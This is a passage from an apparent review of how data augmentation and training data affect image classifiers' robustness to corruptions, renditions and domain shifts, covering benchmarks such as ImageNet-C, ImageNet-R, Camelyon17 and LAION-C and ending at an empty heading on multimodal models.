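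Spatial frequency may account for some of this. Yang and colleagues found that their methods reduced errors mainly at middle and high frequencies. Mintun and colleagues, trying to explain the losses of Stylized-ImageNet, had noted that ImageNet-C-bar contains fewer high-frequency corruptions than ImageNet-C. A method that only makes a network less sensitive to fine detail would then gain less on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, whether or not its training images resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions. This could apply to Patch Gaussian too, since training on noise also reduces sensitivity to fine detail. The shrinking gains are thus weaker evidence for the similarity account than the control models alone suggest, and the account depends more on the pair-by-pair results on CIFAR-10-C.

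### Later tests of the similarity account

On ImageNet, too, the augmentation scheme that produced images closer to the corrupted ones gave higher accuracy on corruptions. In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) applied random filters, smooth warps and random colour changes to images and blended the results with the originals. For each of 1,000 photographs, they generated 100 augmented versions and 75 corrupted ones, then found the augmented version nearest to each corrupted one in the representation of a separate network. The average distance (in thousandths) was 25.4 for the unaltered photographs, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 38.1% with standard training, 48.3% with AugMix and 55.0% with PRIME.

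PRIME adds no random noise to its images, yet on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C its colour changes alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%. Modas and colleagues showed that blending a recoloured copy with the original can produce a speckled image much like a noisy one, and they attribute much of the improvement to this. On blurs, unlike on noise, AugMix images looked closer to the corruptions than PRIME images did, and AugMix was also more accurate than PRIME trained with the ordinary loss. These comparisons involve few augmentation schemes, which differ in more than how closely their images resemble the corruptions. Even if resemblance to the ImageNet-C corruptions explains success on them, that is no reason to expect the same success elsewhere.

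*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen augmentation schemes on both kinds of corruption. The table gives accuracy gains over ordinary training on CIFAR-100, in percentage points. Ordinary training scored 48.1% on the 15 standard corruptions and 46.7% on the C-bar corruptions, so the two tests were about equally hard.

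| Augmentation | Gain on standard corruptions | Gain on C-bar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| TrivialAugment | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| AugMix | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Random Erasing with noise | 14.3 | 9.3 |
| Random Erasing | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Mixup with CutMix | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| Synthetic images | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Synthetic images, style transfer and TrivialAugment | 23.0 | 15.0 |

TrivialAugment, which picks a random alteration for each image, kept 71% of its gains, and AugMix kept 78%. But Random Erasing, which blanks out part of each image, helped much more on the C-bar corruptions than on the standard ones. So did combining Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

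The similarity account can explain at least some of the gains that grow on the new corruptions. The CIFAR version of C-bar contains a checkerboard and a corruption made of lines, which may resemble erased or pasted regions more than anything in the standard set does. Siedel and colleagues didn't measure the distances between these corruptions and the augmentations, so the explanation is untested. If this explanation is right, C-bar is no more neutral than ImageNet-C, because its corruptions are far from the standard ones but may be close to augmentations that Mintun and colleagues did not test. Yang and colleagues' ImageNet results show a similar reversal, with CutMix 3.7 points worse than AutoAugment in mean corruption error on ImageNet-C but 0.5 points better on ImageNet-C-bar.

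The difference between the two tests has also persisted despite large improvements in accuracy. With longer training and some added noise, Siedel and colleagues' best CIFAR-100 network reached 74.9% on the standard corruptions, above the previous best method, but 64.3% on C-bar. That gap is 10.6 points, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training.

### Closeness to the original image instead

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, propose that robustness to any test corruption depends on whether the augmentation scheme produces images close to the original. A small change to the input can have the same effect on a network's output as a small change to its weights. So if training keeps the loss low for all images in a small region around each original, the loss should also stay low when the weights change a little. A solution with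 this property is called a flat minimum. Yoo and Yoon derive an upper limit on the error under a new distribution, which is tighter for flatter solutions.

This account would explain why some schemes help even with dissimilar corruptions. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix all produced some images very close to the originals and reduced error on both the standard and the C-bar corruptions. DeepAugment and a style-transfer scheme produced almost no such images and increased error on both.

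However, the theory guarantees little about very different images. Its limit on the error includes half the distance between the test distribution and the original training distribution, which augmentation does not reduce. If corrupted images can almost always be distinguished from clean ones, this half-distance alone is close to 1, or 100% error, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

The share of augmented images close to the originals also doesn't predict the size of the gains. On CIFAR-100, about 2% of AugMix images were within a distance of 0.1 of the original, compared with about 0.1% for PixMix, yet PixMix had the lower error on the standard corruptions (35.1% against 42.6%). On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had nearly the same share of nearby images, but DeepAugment reduced error on ImageNet-C by 12.7 points and AugMix by only 0.03. Yoo and Yoon may have identified a condition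 that helps augmentation work in general, but the choice of alterations clearly matters too. The two accounts are compatible, since a scheme can give a modest benefit across many corruptions and a larger one on those it resembles.

### Keeping the test separate

Mintun and colleagues treat augmentations as training examples and corruptions as test examples. By the standards of ordinary machine learning, both datasets are tiny, with about ten basic alterations for training and 15 corruptions for testing. They recommend reserving a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, as is done with images. The extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for validation are unsuitable because they look too much like the main 15. Rusak and colleagues trained on one of these extras, speckle noise, before testing on ImageNet-C. Similarity might also help explain why researchers disagree about whether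 gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real-world changes, since some of those changes may look more like the corruptions than others do.

Papers vary in how strictly they separate training augmentations from test corruptions. *BIRD* (2025), on transferring robust behaviour between networks, draws its out-of-distribution corruptions from the 19 types in the full ImageNet-C collection, including speckle noise. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), on detecting faults in images, is stricter. Its tests changed zoom and brightness, so the researchers trained one version of their system with all their augmentations and another without the zoom and photometric ones. The full version did better on clean images, but they based their conclusions about robustness on the restricted version. They still trained that version with blur and noise,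 which they acknowledge may have contributed to its robustness.

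## From photographs to drawings, and from one hospital to another

Many practical changes in images go beyond corruptions. A classifier trained on photographs may receive drawings, and a hospital may use a tumour detector trained on other hospitals' slides. Researchers call each source or style of image a domain. Changing domain can alter texture, background, viewpoint and the mix of objects all at once, and the usual augmentations may include nothing similar. Two large studies from 2020 reached conflicting conclusions about whether robustness to artificial distortions helps in these cases.

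### Drawings, storefronts and clothes

Hendrycks and colleagues tested augmentation on four new datasets. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. The other two have their own training images and change one property at a time. In StreetView StoreFronts, networks learn to recognise 20 kinds of business from 200,000 pictures taken in North America in 2019. The test pictures come from France, from earlier years or from an older camera. DeepFashion Remixed contains pictures of clothing and varies the garments' size, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of each garment is hidden.

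The same team introduced DeepAugment, which distorts photographs by passing them through a randomly altered image-processing network, for instance one with some weights set to zero or their signs reversed. They used two such networks, one built to compress pictures and one built to increase their resolution, and trained the classifier on the clean photographs and both distorted sets. The choice of image network seems to matter little, since small untrained networks with random weights worked even better on ImageNet-R than either of these two alone.

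The table gives error rates in percent. All networks are ResNet-50s, and the first column covers ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R.

| Augmentation | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Real blur | Storefronts, North America | Storefronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 7.9 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
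| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 51.7 | – | – |

DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points and left the error on photographs almost unchanged. This is clear evidence that training on distorted photographs can help with drawings and toys, though the network still misclassified more than half of the renditions.

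The error on storefront images roughly doubled in France regardless of the augmentation used, and DeepAugment made it slightly worse both there and in the training region. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the different building styles and shop design in France. Changes of year and camera raised the error only slightly, so augmentation could not reduce it much.

Augmentation did not help much with clothing either. DeepAugment raised mean average precision (higher is better) from 77.6 to 79.7 on unchanged images, but only from 55.1 to 56.3 on average over the eight changed test sets.

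### Separating robustness from accuracy

The other study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. It focused on natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images. One of these, ImageNetV2, contains photographs collected by repeating the procedure ImageNet's creators used for their test set. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes. Others use neighbouring video frames, or photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

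Comparing accuracy on such tests can mislead, because a better classifier usually does better everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same acc₁. They estimated β by fitting a line to the rescaled accuracies of 78 models trained without any robustness technique. Suppose ordinary models with 76% accuracy on the standard test score 64% on the shifted one. A model that scores 76% and 66% then has an effective robustness of 2 points.

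Ordinary models fell almost perfectly on the line for ImageNetV2, and robustness techniques rarely raised a model above it. Among the models with special training, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. The corresponding correlation for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to cause errors, was −0.05.

The same pattern holds for individual models. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58.3% accuracy over all the corruptions in the study, against 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2, their effective robustness was −0.1 and −0.8 points respectively. The augmented model therefore gained almost 17 points of accuracy on corruptions but less than one point of effective robustness on new photographs. Another network, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost 1 point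 of accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. Across neighbouring video frames, the two networks lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural ones. Among the techniques they examined, the main exception was training on larger and more varied image collections, and even that did not always help.

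### Does similarity explain the disagreement?

The two studies mostly used different test images. When Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R to their tests, they confirmed the benefit: DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points with a ResNet-50 and 11.2 with a larger network. They also found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The measurements therefore do not conflict, and higher accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot explain the gain on renditions.

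Pooling different kinds of models also hid part of the relationship between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R. The correlation was 0.35 across all the specially trained models, but 0.76 without the adversarially trained models and those trained on extra data.

Augmentation helps on some natural shifts and not on others. Mintun and colleagues suggested that this depends on how closely the artificial distortions resemble the real change. They did not test the idea, but the published figures allow a rough check.

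Real blur is the closest match to an artificial corruption, and every augmentation in the table above reduced errors on it. The benefit was smaller than on simulated blur. Hendrycks and colleagues report that DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the average error on four simulated blurs from 65% to 45%, but lowered the error on real blur only from 58.7% to 51.7%. For AugMix alone, the reductions were 11 and 4.3 points. Only about a third to two fifths of the gain carried over, even for a good match.

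The results for renditions fit as well. Paintings and embroidery have unusual textures, and the augmentations that alter texture in varied ways reduced the error by 5 to 6 points, compared with 1.8 for speckle noise. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs with no obvious distortion to simulate, and common image filters can't simulate the differences between American and French shopfronts.

One result is the opposite of what one would expect from similarity. The blank patches of Random Erasing look more like an object blocking the view than style transfer does, but on heavily hidden clothes, Random Erasing raised the score only from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer raised it to 43.2. These differences are small.

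ImageNetV2 may also show little gain from augmentation because there is little lost accuracy to recover. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for statistical bias in how its creators selected the photographs shrinks the accuracy drop from 11–14 points to 3.6.

Similarity is thus a plausible partial explanation, but it is easy to judge two things similar once the results are known. The distance that Mintun and colleagues devised can't be used to check such judgments in its current form, because it compares the representation of an image before and after a transform, and a painting of a lighthouse has no matching photograph to use as the "before".

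### Changing only what should not matter

If augmentation works best when it resembles the change a model will face, researchers can design it to do so. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) propose a principle for this. They classify each feature of an image by whether it varies between domains and whether it helps predict the label in domains absent from the model's training data.

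Wildlife cameras are a good example. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share nearly the same background. Gao and colleagues call features such as the exact position of two trees spurious, because they vary between cameras and don't help identify the animals at a new site. Habitat also varies between cameras, but it is useful because African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. When the animal is blurred or half hidden, the habitat may be the best clue. A targeted augmentation randomises the spurious features and keeps the useful ones.

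The difficulty with spurious features is that they can match the label by chance when there are few training domains. More pictures from the same cameras do not help, since they repeat the same coincidences. Gao and colleagues proved this for a linear regression model with unlimited data from each of D training domains. Let p be the number of features that vary between domains, and let C be the extra error, compared with the best possible linear model, of one that ignores all of them. The expected extra error on new domains is then:

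- without augmentation, at least C × (1 − D/p) if D is less than p
- with every domain-dependent feature randomised, exactly C
- with only the spurious ones randomised, at most C times a quantity that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D, once D is large enough compared with the number of useful features

With 50 domains and 505 such features, the unaugmented model has at least 90% of the extra error C. Generic augmentations such as flips have the same lower bound, because they do not vary the features that differ between domains. Randomising everything does not solve the problem either, because it removes useful information about the habitat along with the trees.

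### Cameras, tissue slides and bird calls

For the wildlife dataset iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras, the researchers used Copy-Paste. This method cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty picture from another training camera that recorded the same species, which changes the trees and the light but roughly preserves the habitat. Choosing cameras by species scored 36.5, about as well as restricting the pasting to cameras in the same country, which scored 36.7.

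Camelyon17 contains patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect whether a patch contains a tumour. Laboratories colour the tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and the shades differ between hospitals. In the training data, the shade happens to correlate with the presence of a tumour. Stain Color Jitter converts each pixel's colour into estimated amounts of dye, multiplies the amounts by random factors close to 1, adds small random shifts, and converts the result back into a colour. It does not change the shapes of the cells, which reveal whether there is a tumour but also differ between hospitals because some treat more advanced cancers.

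BirdCalls applies the idea to sound recordings, which the researchers turned into images of frequency over time. They pasted bird calls onto background recordings from the same region and varied the intensity to imitate different microphone settings.

All scores below come from cameras, hospitals or microphones that were not in the training data. Camelyon17 uses average accuracy. The other two use macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each species, then averages those scores, so rare species count as much as common ones.

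| Dataset | Measure | No augmentation | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 (%) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | accuracy (%) | 65.2 | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | macro F1 (%) | 27.8 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

The best other method on the two image datasets was RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of standard alterations, and the best on BirdCalls was a random sound filter. Some generic augmentations made results worse. CutMix, for example, lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 to 60.9%, perhaps because it mixes cells from different patches.

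The hospital result is the most impressive because the model scored only about 6 points lower at a new hospital than the 96.7% it scored on new patches from its training hospitals. The loss remained large elsewhere. With targeted augmentation, the BirdCalls model scored 75.6 on familiar microphones, twice its score on new ones.

Gao and colleagues tested whether keeping the useful features mattered. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera lowered the iWildCam score from 36.5 to 34.7, and pasting bird calls across regions lowered the BirdCalls score from 37.8 to 33.7. Both versions still beat every other method in the comparison, so most of the gain came from varying the background at all, and a smaller part from choosing it carefully. The linear theory, which assumes unlimited data, underestimates the benefit of such indiscriminate changes. In the team's simulations with fewer examples,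 randomising everything helped when there were few domains.

### What the designer has to know

Targeted augmentation can be designed without pictures from the new camera or hospital, but the designer must know which features are likely to change there and which of those carry no information about the label. The designer also needs a way to alter those features separately. Copy-Paste relies on outlines of the animals, and Stain Color Jitter relies on a known relation between dye and colour. No such tool exists for turning a North American street into a French one.

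The new domain also has to resemble the training domains in the ways the method assumes. The theory assumes that training and test domains come from the same population. Copy-Paste relies on species staying in their usual habitats, so it would be a poor choice for recognising elephants in a zoo. Gao and colleagues also chose their training settings using labelled data from additional cameras for iWildCam and from another hospital for Camelyon17, so those results depended on some information about unfamiliar domains.

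The strength of the alterations matters too. Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, compared two levels of random stain variation on Camelyon17. Accuracy at the test hospital was 63.9% without augmentation, 80.4% with mild variation and 88.4% with variation four times as strong. Hong's method measures how much the stain varies among 1,000 training images, then searches within that range for the change that causes the greatest loss and trains on it. Accuracy was 93.9% with this method and 71.4% when the search looked for the least harmful change instead.

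A competing method that searched for harmful changes in general colour, contrast and sharpness scored 56.4%, below the network without augmentation. Both scores varied by 7 to 11 points between training runs, so the method may not have made the network worse, but it clearly did not help as much as stain variation did.

Hong also derives a guarantee that a new hospital's stain will fall within the measured range with at least 95% confidence. The inequality behind it requires new images to come from the same distribution as the 1,000 measured ones. Those came from only three hospitals, and a fourth may use a different dye or scanner. The accuracy at the test hospital is better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

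### Borrowing from the target domain

Some recent methods replace expert knowledge with information from the target domain. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled images from that domain. It mixes the strengths of a training image's wave patterns with those of a target image, most heavily at the frequencies to which the classifier is most sensitive. It keeps the positions of the training image's waves, which preserve much of the layout. Finally, it blends in some of the target image's pixels.

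D-GAP scored 36.8 on iWildCam, 96.4 on Camelyon17 and 40.7 on BirdCalls, all higher than the scores for hand-designed augmentations. These results are not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' because D-GAP had access to target images, and its network already reached 91.4% on Camelyon17 without augmentation, against 65.2% for theirs. Pixel blending alone reduced that 91.4% to 69.8%, so access to target images does not guarantee improvement.

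The method also helped with changes of style. PACS contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and researchers train on three of the styles and test on the fourth. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on sketches from 76.8% to 86.0%, and average accuracy across the four styles from 84.1% to 89.0%.

Text-to-image generators are another source of target-like images. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the usual approach as changing an image's style but not its content, and notes that the generators need no samples from the target domain. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) tested such generators with 20 photographs from each of 345 classes and prompts that named the target style, such as a sketch. Accuracy improved considerably on clipart, paintings and sketches but little on quick line drawings,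 which the generator probably could not imitate well. This fits the similarity account. The test domains were new to the classifier's original training set, but someone had to know their names to write the prompts, and the generator had probably learned from similar pictures.

In pathology, many groups now start from large models that others have pretrained on tissue images. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) notes that this pretraining already includes strong augmentation, such as flips and rotations. It still found that combining predictions over quarter turns and mirror images consistently improved classifiers built on these models, with larger gains for weaker models, which suggests that the models do not fully ignore orientation. Differences between laboratories also remain a problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner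 bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains from further training aimed specifically at variation in stains and scanners.

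## Models trained on web-scale image collections

Most of the networks described so far trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets, so researchers could be fairly sure that blurred photographs and drawings were new to them. Many current models train on hundreds of millions of images collected automatically from the web, including grainy, blurred and compressed photographs, cartoons and sketches. When such a model does well on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, it may have learned to cope with unfamiliar images, or it may have seen similar images in training.

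### Invariance from the images themselves

A varied image collection can have the same effect as augmentation. If it contains photos of dogs in bright and dim light, all labelled "dog", a network can lower its training loss by ignoring the lighting.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared the two sources of invariance. They tested copies of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. The copies were either untrained, trained on ImageNet without augmentation, or trained with the standard random crops and horizontal flips. Invariance to each alteration was scored as 1 minus a form of the normalised invariance error, so a score of 1 means perfect invariance.

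Training on ImageNet made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, even without augmentation. Augmentation made them slightly more invariant to shifts, barely affected invariance to scale, and had mixed effects on invariance to the other transformations. Training made the networks less invariant to rotation and shear than they had been with random weights.

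These changes partly matched the variation in the photographs. Bouchacourt and colleagues searched for alterations that made two images of the same class more alike in a network's representation. The best alteration for a class was a change in appearance 78% of the time and seldom a geometric one. Training tended to increase invariance to the alterations that ranked highly. Rotation ranked first for textiles such as velvet and wool, which have no right way up. Most other objects appear upright in photographs, so invariance to rotation is of little use for them.

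Bouchacourt and colleagues concluded that invariance comes mainly from the training data and that augmentation only adds to it. But they tested only crops and flips, so their result does not mean that training on noise or rotation adds little. A small increase in measured invariance can also accompany a large gain in accuracy. Random cropping, for example, raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%.

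### Removing the drawings

If the training data are the main source of invariance, a model's success on drawings may depend on the drawings in its training set. CLIP is a good test case. This OpenAI method trains an image network and a text network together so that the representation of a picture matches that of its caption. Models trained this way on web data do far better on ImageNet-R than older networks.

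Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing drawings and other renditions from the training data. They started with about 200 million images, after removing near-duplicates, from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They labelled 19,000 by hand as natural (fine, realistic texture), renditions (flat or simplified texture) or ambiguous (mixed or unclear cases). They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, and set them strictly enough that 98% of the images selected for each category were correct on a validation set.

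The classifiers excluded most of the collection but identified about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions therefore made up at least 7.9% of the LAION images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet by the same standard. The team also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, which were more mixed than their names suggest. Only 15,847 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R passed as clear renditions.

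The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. The table gives accuracy in percent on the cleaned tests, averaged over five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
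| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The CLIP model trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. Adding more photographs did not reduce the loss, which was about as large at every training size from 4 million to 57 million images. On Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness, the model did much worse on renditions than other CLIP models and came close to networks trained on ImageNet.

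A random selection from LAION also contains many ambiguous images, which could have helped with drawings. The two mixed training sets rule this out as the main explanation, because they contain only clear photographs and renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in each set, so some of the gain may come from objects that people draw more often than they photograph.

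Their result also corrects an earlier study, in which Mayilvahanan and several of the same colleagues removed the LAION images most similar to the test images and found that CLIP still did well. This suggested that CLIP could generalise to new styles. The new classifiers showed that at least 11 million renditions had remained in that training set, because removing near-copies of the test images did not remove other images in the same styles.

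Training on photographs helped somewhat with drawings. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, and models that trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

### Are the ImageNet-C corruptions still unfamiliar?

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital effects. They argue that a model trained on LAION has probably encountered all of these, so a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that it can handle a new distortion.

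LAION-C, a benchmark designed to replace ImageNet-C, uses six highly artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the representations of two image collections differ overall, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. Models trained on web data also did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, even when both tests used the same 16 broad categories.

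The lower accuracy is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that were hard for current models, and a distortion can be hard without being new. The FID comparison is more direct evidence, although no particular distance separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from LAION and retrained, but Li and colleagues did not do the same with noisy and blurred pictures. Exposure during training is therefore a plausible explanation for high scores on ImageNet-C, but the evidence is less direct than it is for drawings.

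### Six new distortions

The new distortions interfere with texture, outlines, lighting and the visibility of the object.

| Distortion | Effect on the image |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with part of another photograph of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments |
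| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares in a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern |

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which produced 131,040 images. They set the strengths so that the task ranged from very easy to nearly impossible. They tested 58 vision models on the full set and two multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 of the images.

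For comparison, 19 students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose a category, and they could earn a small bonus for high accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the five distortion strengths.

| Model or observer | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
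|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| EVA-02 large | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| Huge vision transformer, CLIP training on LAION | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| Base vision transformer, ImageNet-21k | 47.1 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 17.6 |
| Base vision transformer, CLIP training on LAION | 36.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 19.2 |
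| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| Best human | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average human | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

The best models beat the best human on average, whereas in 2018 people outperformed networks on most distortions. The models' advantage was largest when the distortion covered parts of the picture or changed its brightness. The best human was still ahead on mosaics and, very slightly, on glitched images, and people also beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the best multimodal models of late 2026.

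Training on web-scale data did not guarantee a good result. The base-sized transformer with CLIP training on LAION scored 10.7 points below one trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled version of ImageNet. The CLIP model also divides images into larger patches, which may explain part of the gap. Model size matters too, since the huge transformer scored 20.9 points above the base-sized one with similar training.

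Some distortions that are rare in LAION may still resemble something in a model's training. Li and colleagues suggest that EVA models cope well with covered objects because part of their training consists of filling in hidden parts of images. Those partly hidden images resemble the shape and sticker distortions more closely than ordinary web pictures do. This explanation is incomplete, because a large BEiT-v2 model that also trained on partly hidden images scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

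High accuracy here need not mean that a model's representation is invariant to the distortion. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object on average and shapes cover 93%. Li and colleagues think that some models then rely on whatever background remains visible. They also checked whether models and people made mistakes on the same images, using

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

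where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The values for models and people did not rise much above 0.4, so the models probably reach their high accuracy by different means than people do.

### Training on the new distortions

Li and colleagues tested whether the scores were low because the distortions destroy the information needed to recognise the object. They further trained the huge transformer from the table on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions.

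| Test images | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Average accuracy on the distorted images rose from 57% to 88%, and accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19% to 90%. Most of the images therefore still contained enough information for a correct answer, but the model had not been able to use it. The gain of about 30 points is a rough measure of how much familiarity with a distortion helps, even for a model already trained on two billion web images.

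The team tested the model only on the six distortions used in the further training, so the experiment does not show whether that training helps with others. They suspect that the model learned cues that people would not use. They advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis, because LAION-C would then be useless as a test of new distortions.

### Vision encoders in 2025 and 2026

Recent vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into representations for other programs to use, make few errors on the older benchmarks. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced an encoder that learns from images without labels and tested it by fitting a simple classifier to its representations of ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, this encoder reached 91.1% accuracy and SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and captions, reached 92.2%. The best combination of augmentations in the original ImageNet-R study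 had reached only 46.8%. On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error was 19.6 for DINOv3 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50. These scores are useful for images with ordinary blur or drawings, but they do not show how the encoders would handle new kinds of corruption or image.

Even a familiar corruption can sharply reduce an encoder's accuracy when the rest of the image is unusual. *Semantic Apertures* (November 2026) tested object recognition from silhouettes. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, identified 54.2% of silhouettes on a plain grey background, 15.0% when heavy fog was added, and 6.5% in the complete composite images. Fog is one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, but when it obscures a silhouette's outline, the encoder has no texture or internal detail to use instead.

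*PoseBench* (2026), also from November, measured how well encoders' representations can be used to find objects in a similar pose. The ranking score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.93 on clean templates to 0.74 on real images for DINOv2, from 0.91 to 0.69 for DINOv3, and from 0.90 to 0.63 for CLIP. Good classification across styles therefore does not guarantee that finer information, such as pose, carries over as well.

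Synthetic corruptions can still help to predict which images a classifier will get wrong in the physical world, though they miss many of the failures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on photographs of images shown on a screen or printed on paper. For each classifier, they took the images it classified correctly and ranked them by the probability it gave the right class under nine synthetic corruptions. The riskiest 20% of images accounted for 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. When the images were ranked by confidence on the clean image instead, the riskiest 20% accounted for 58% and 36%.

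### Multimodal models under corruption

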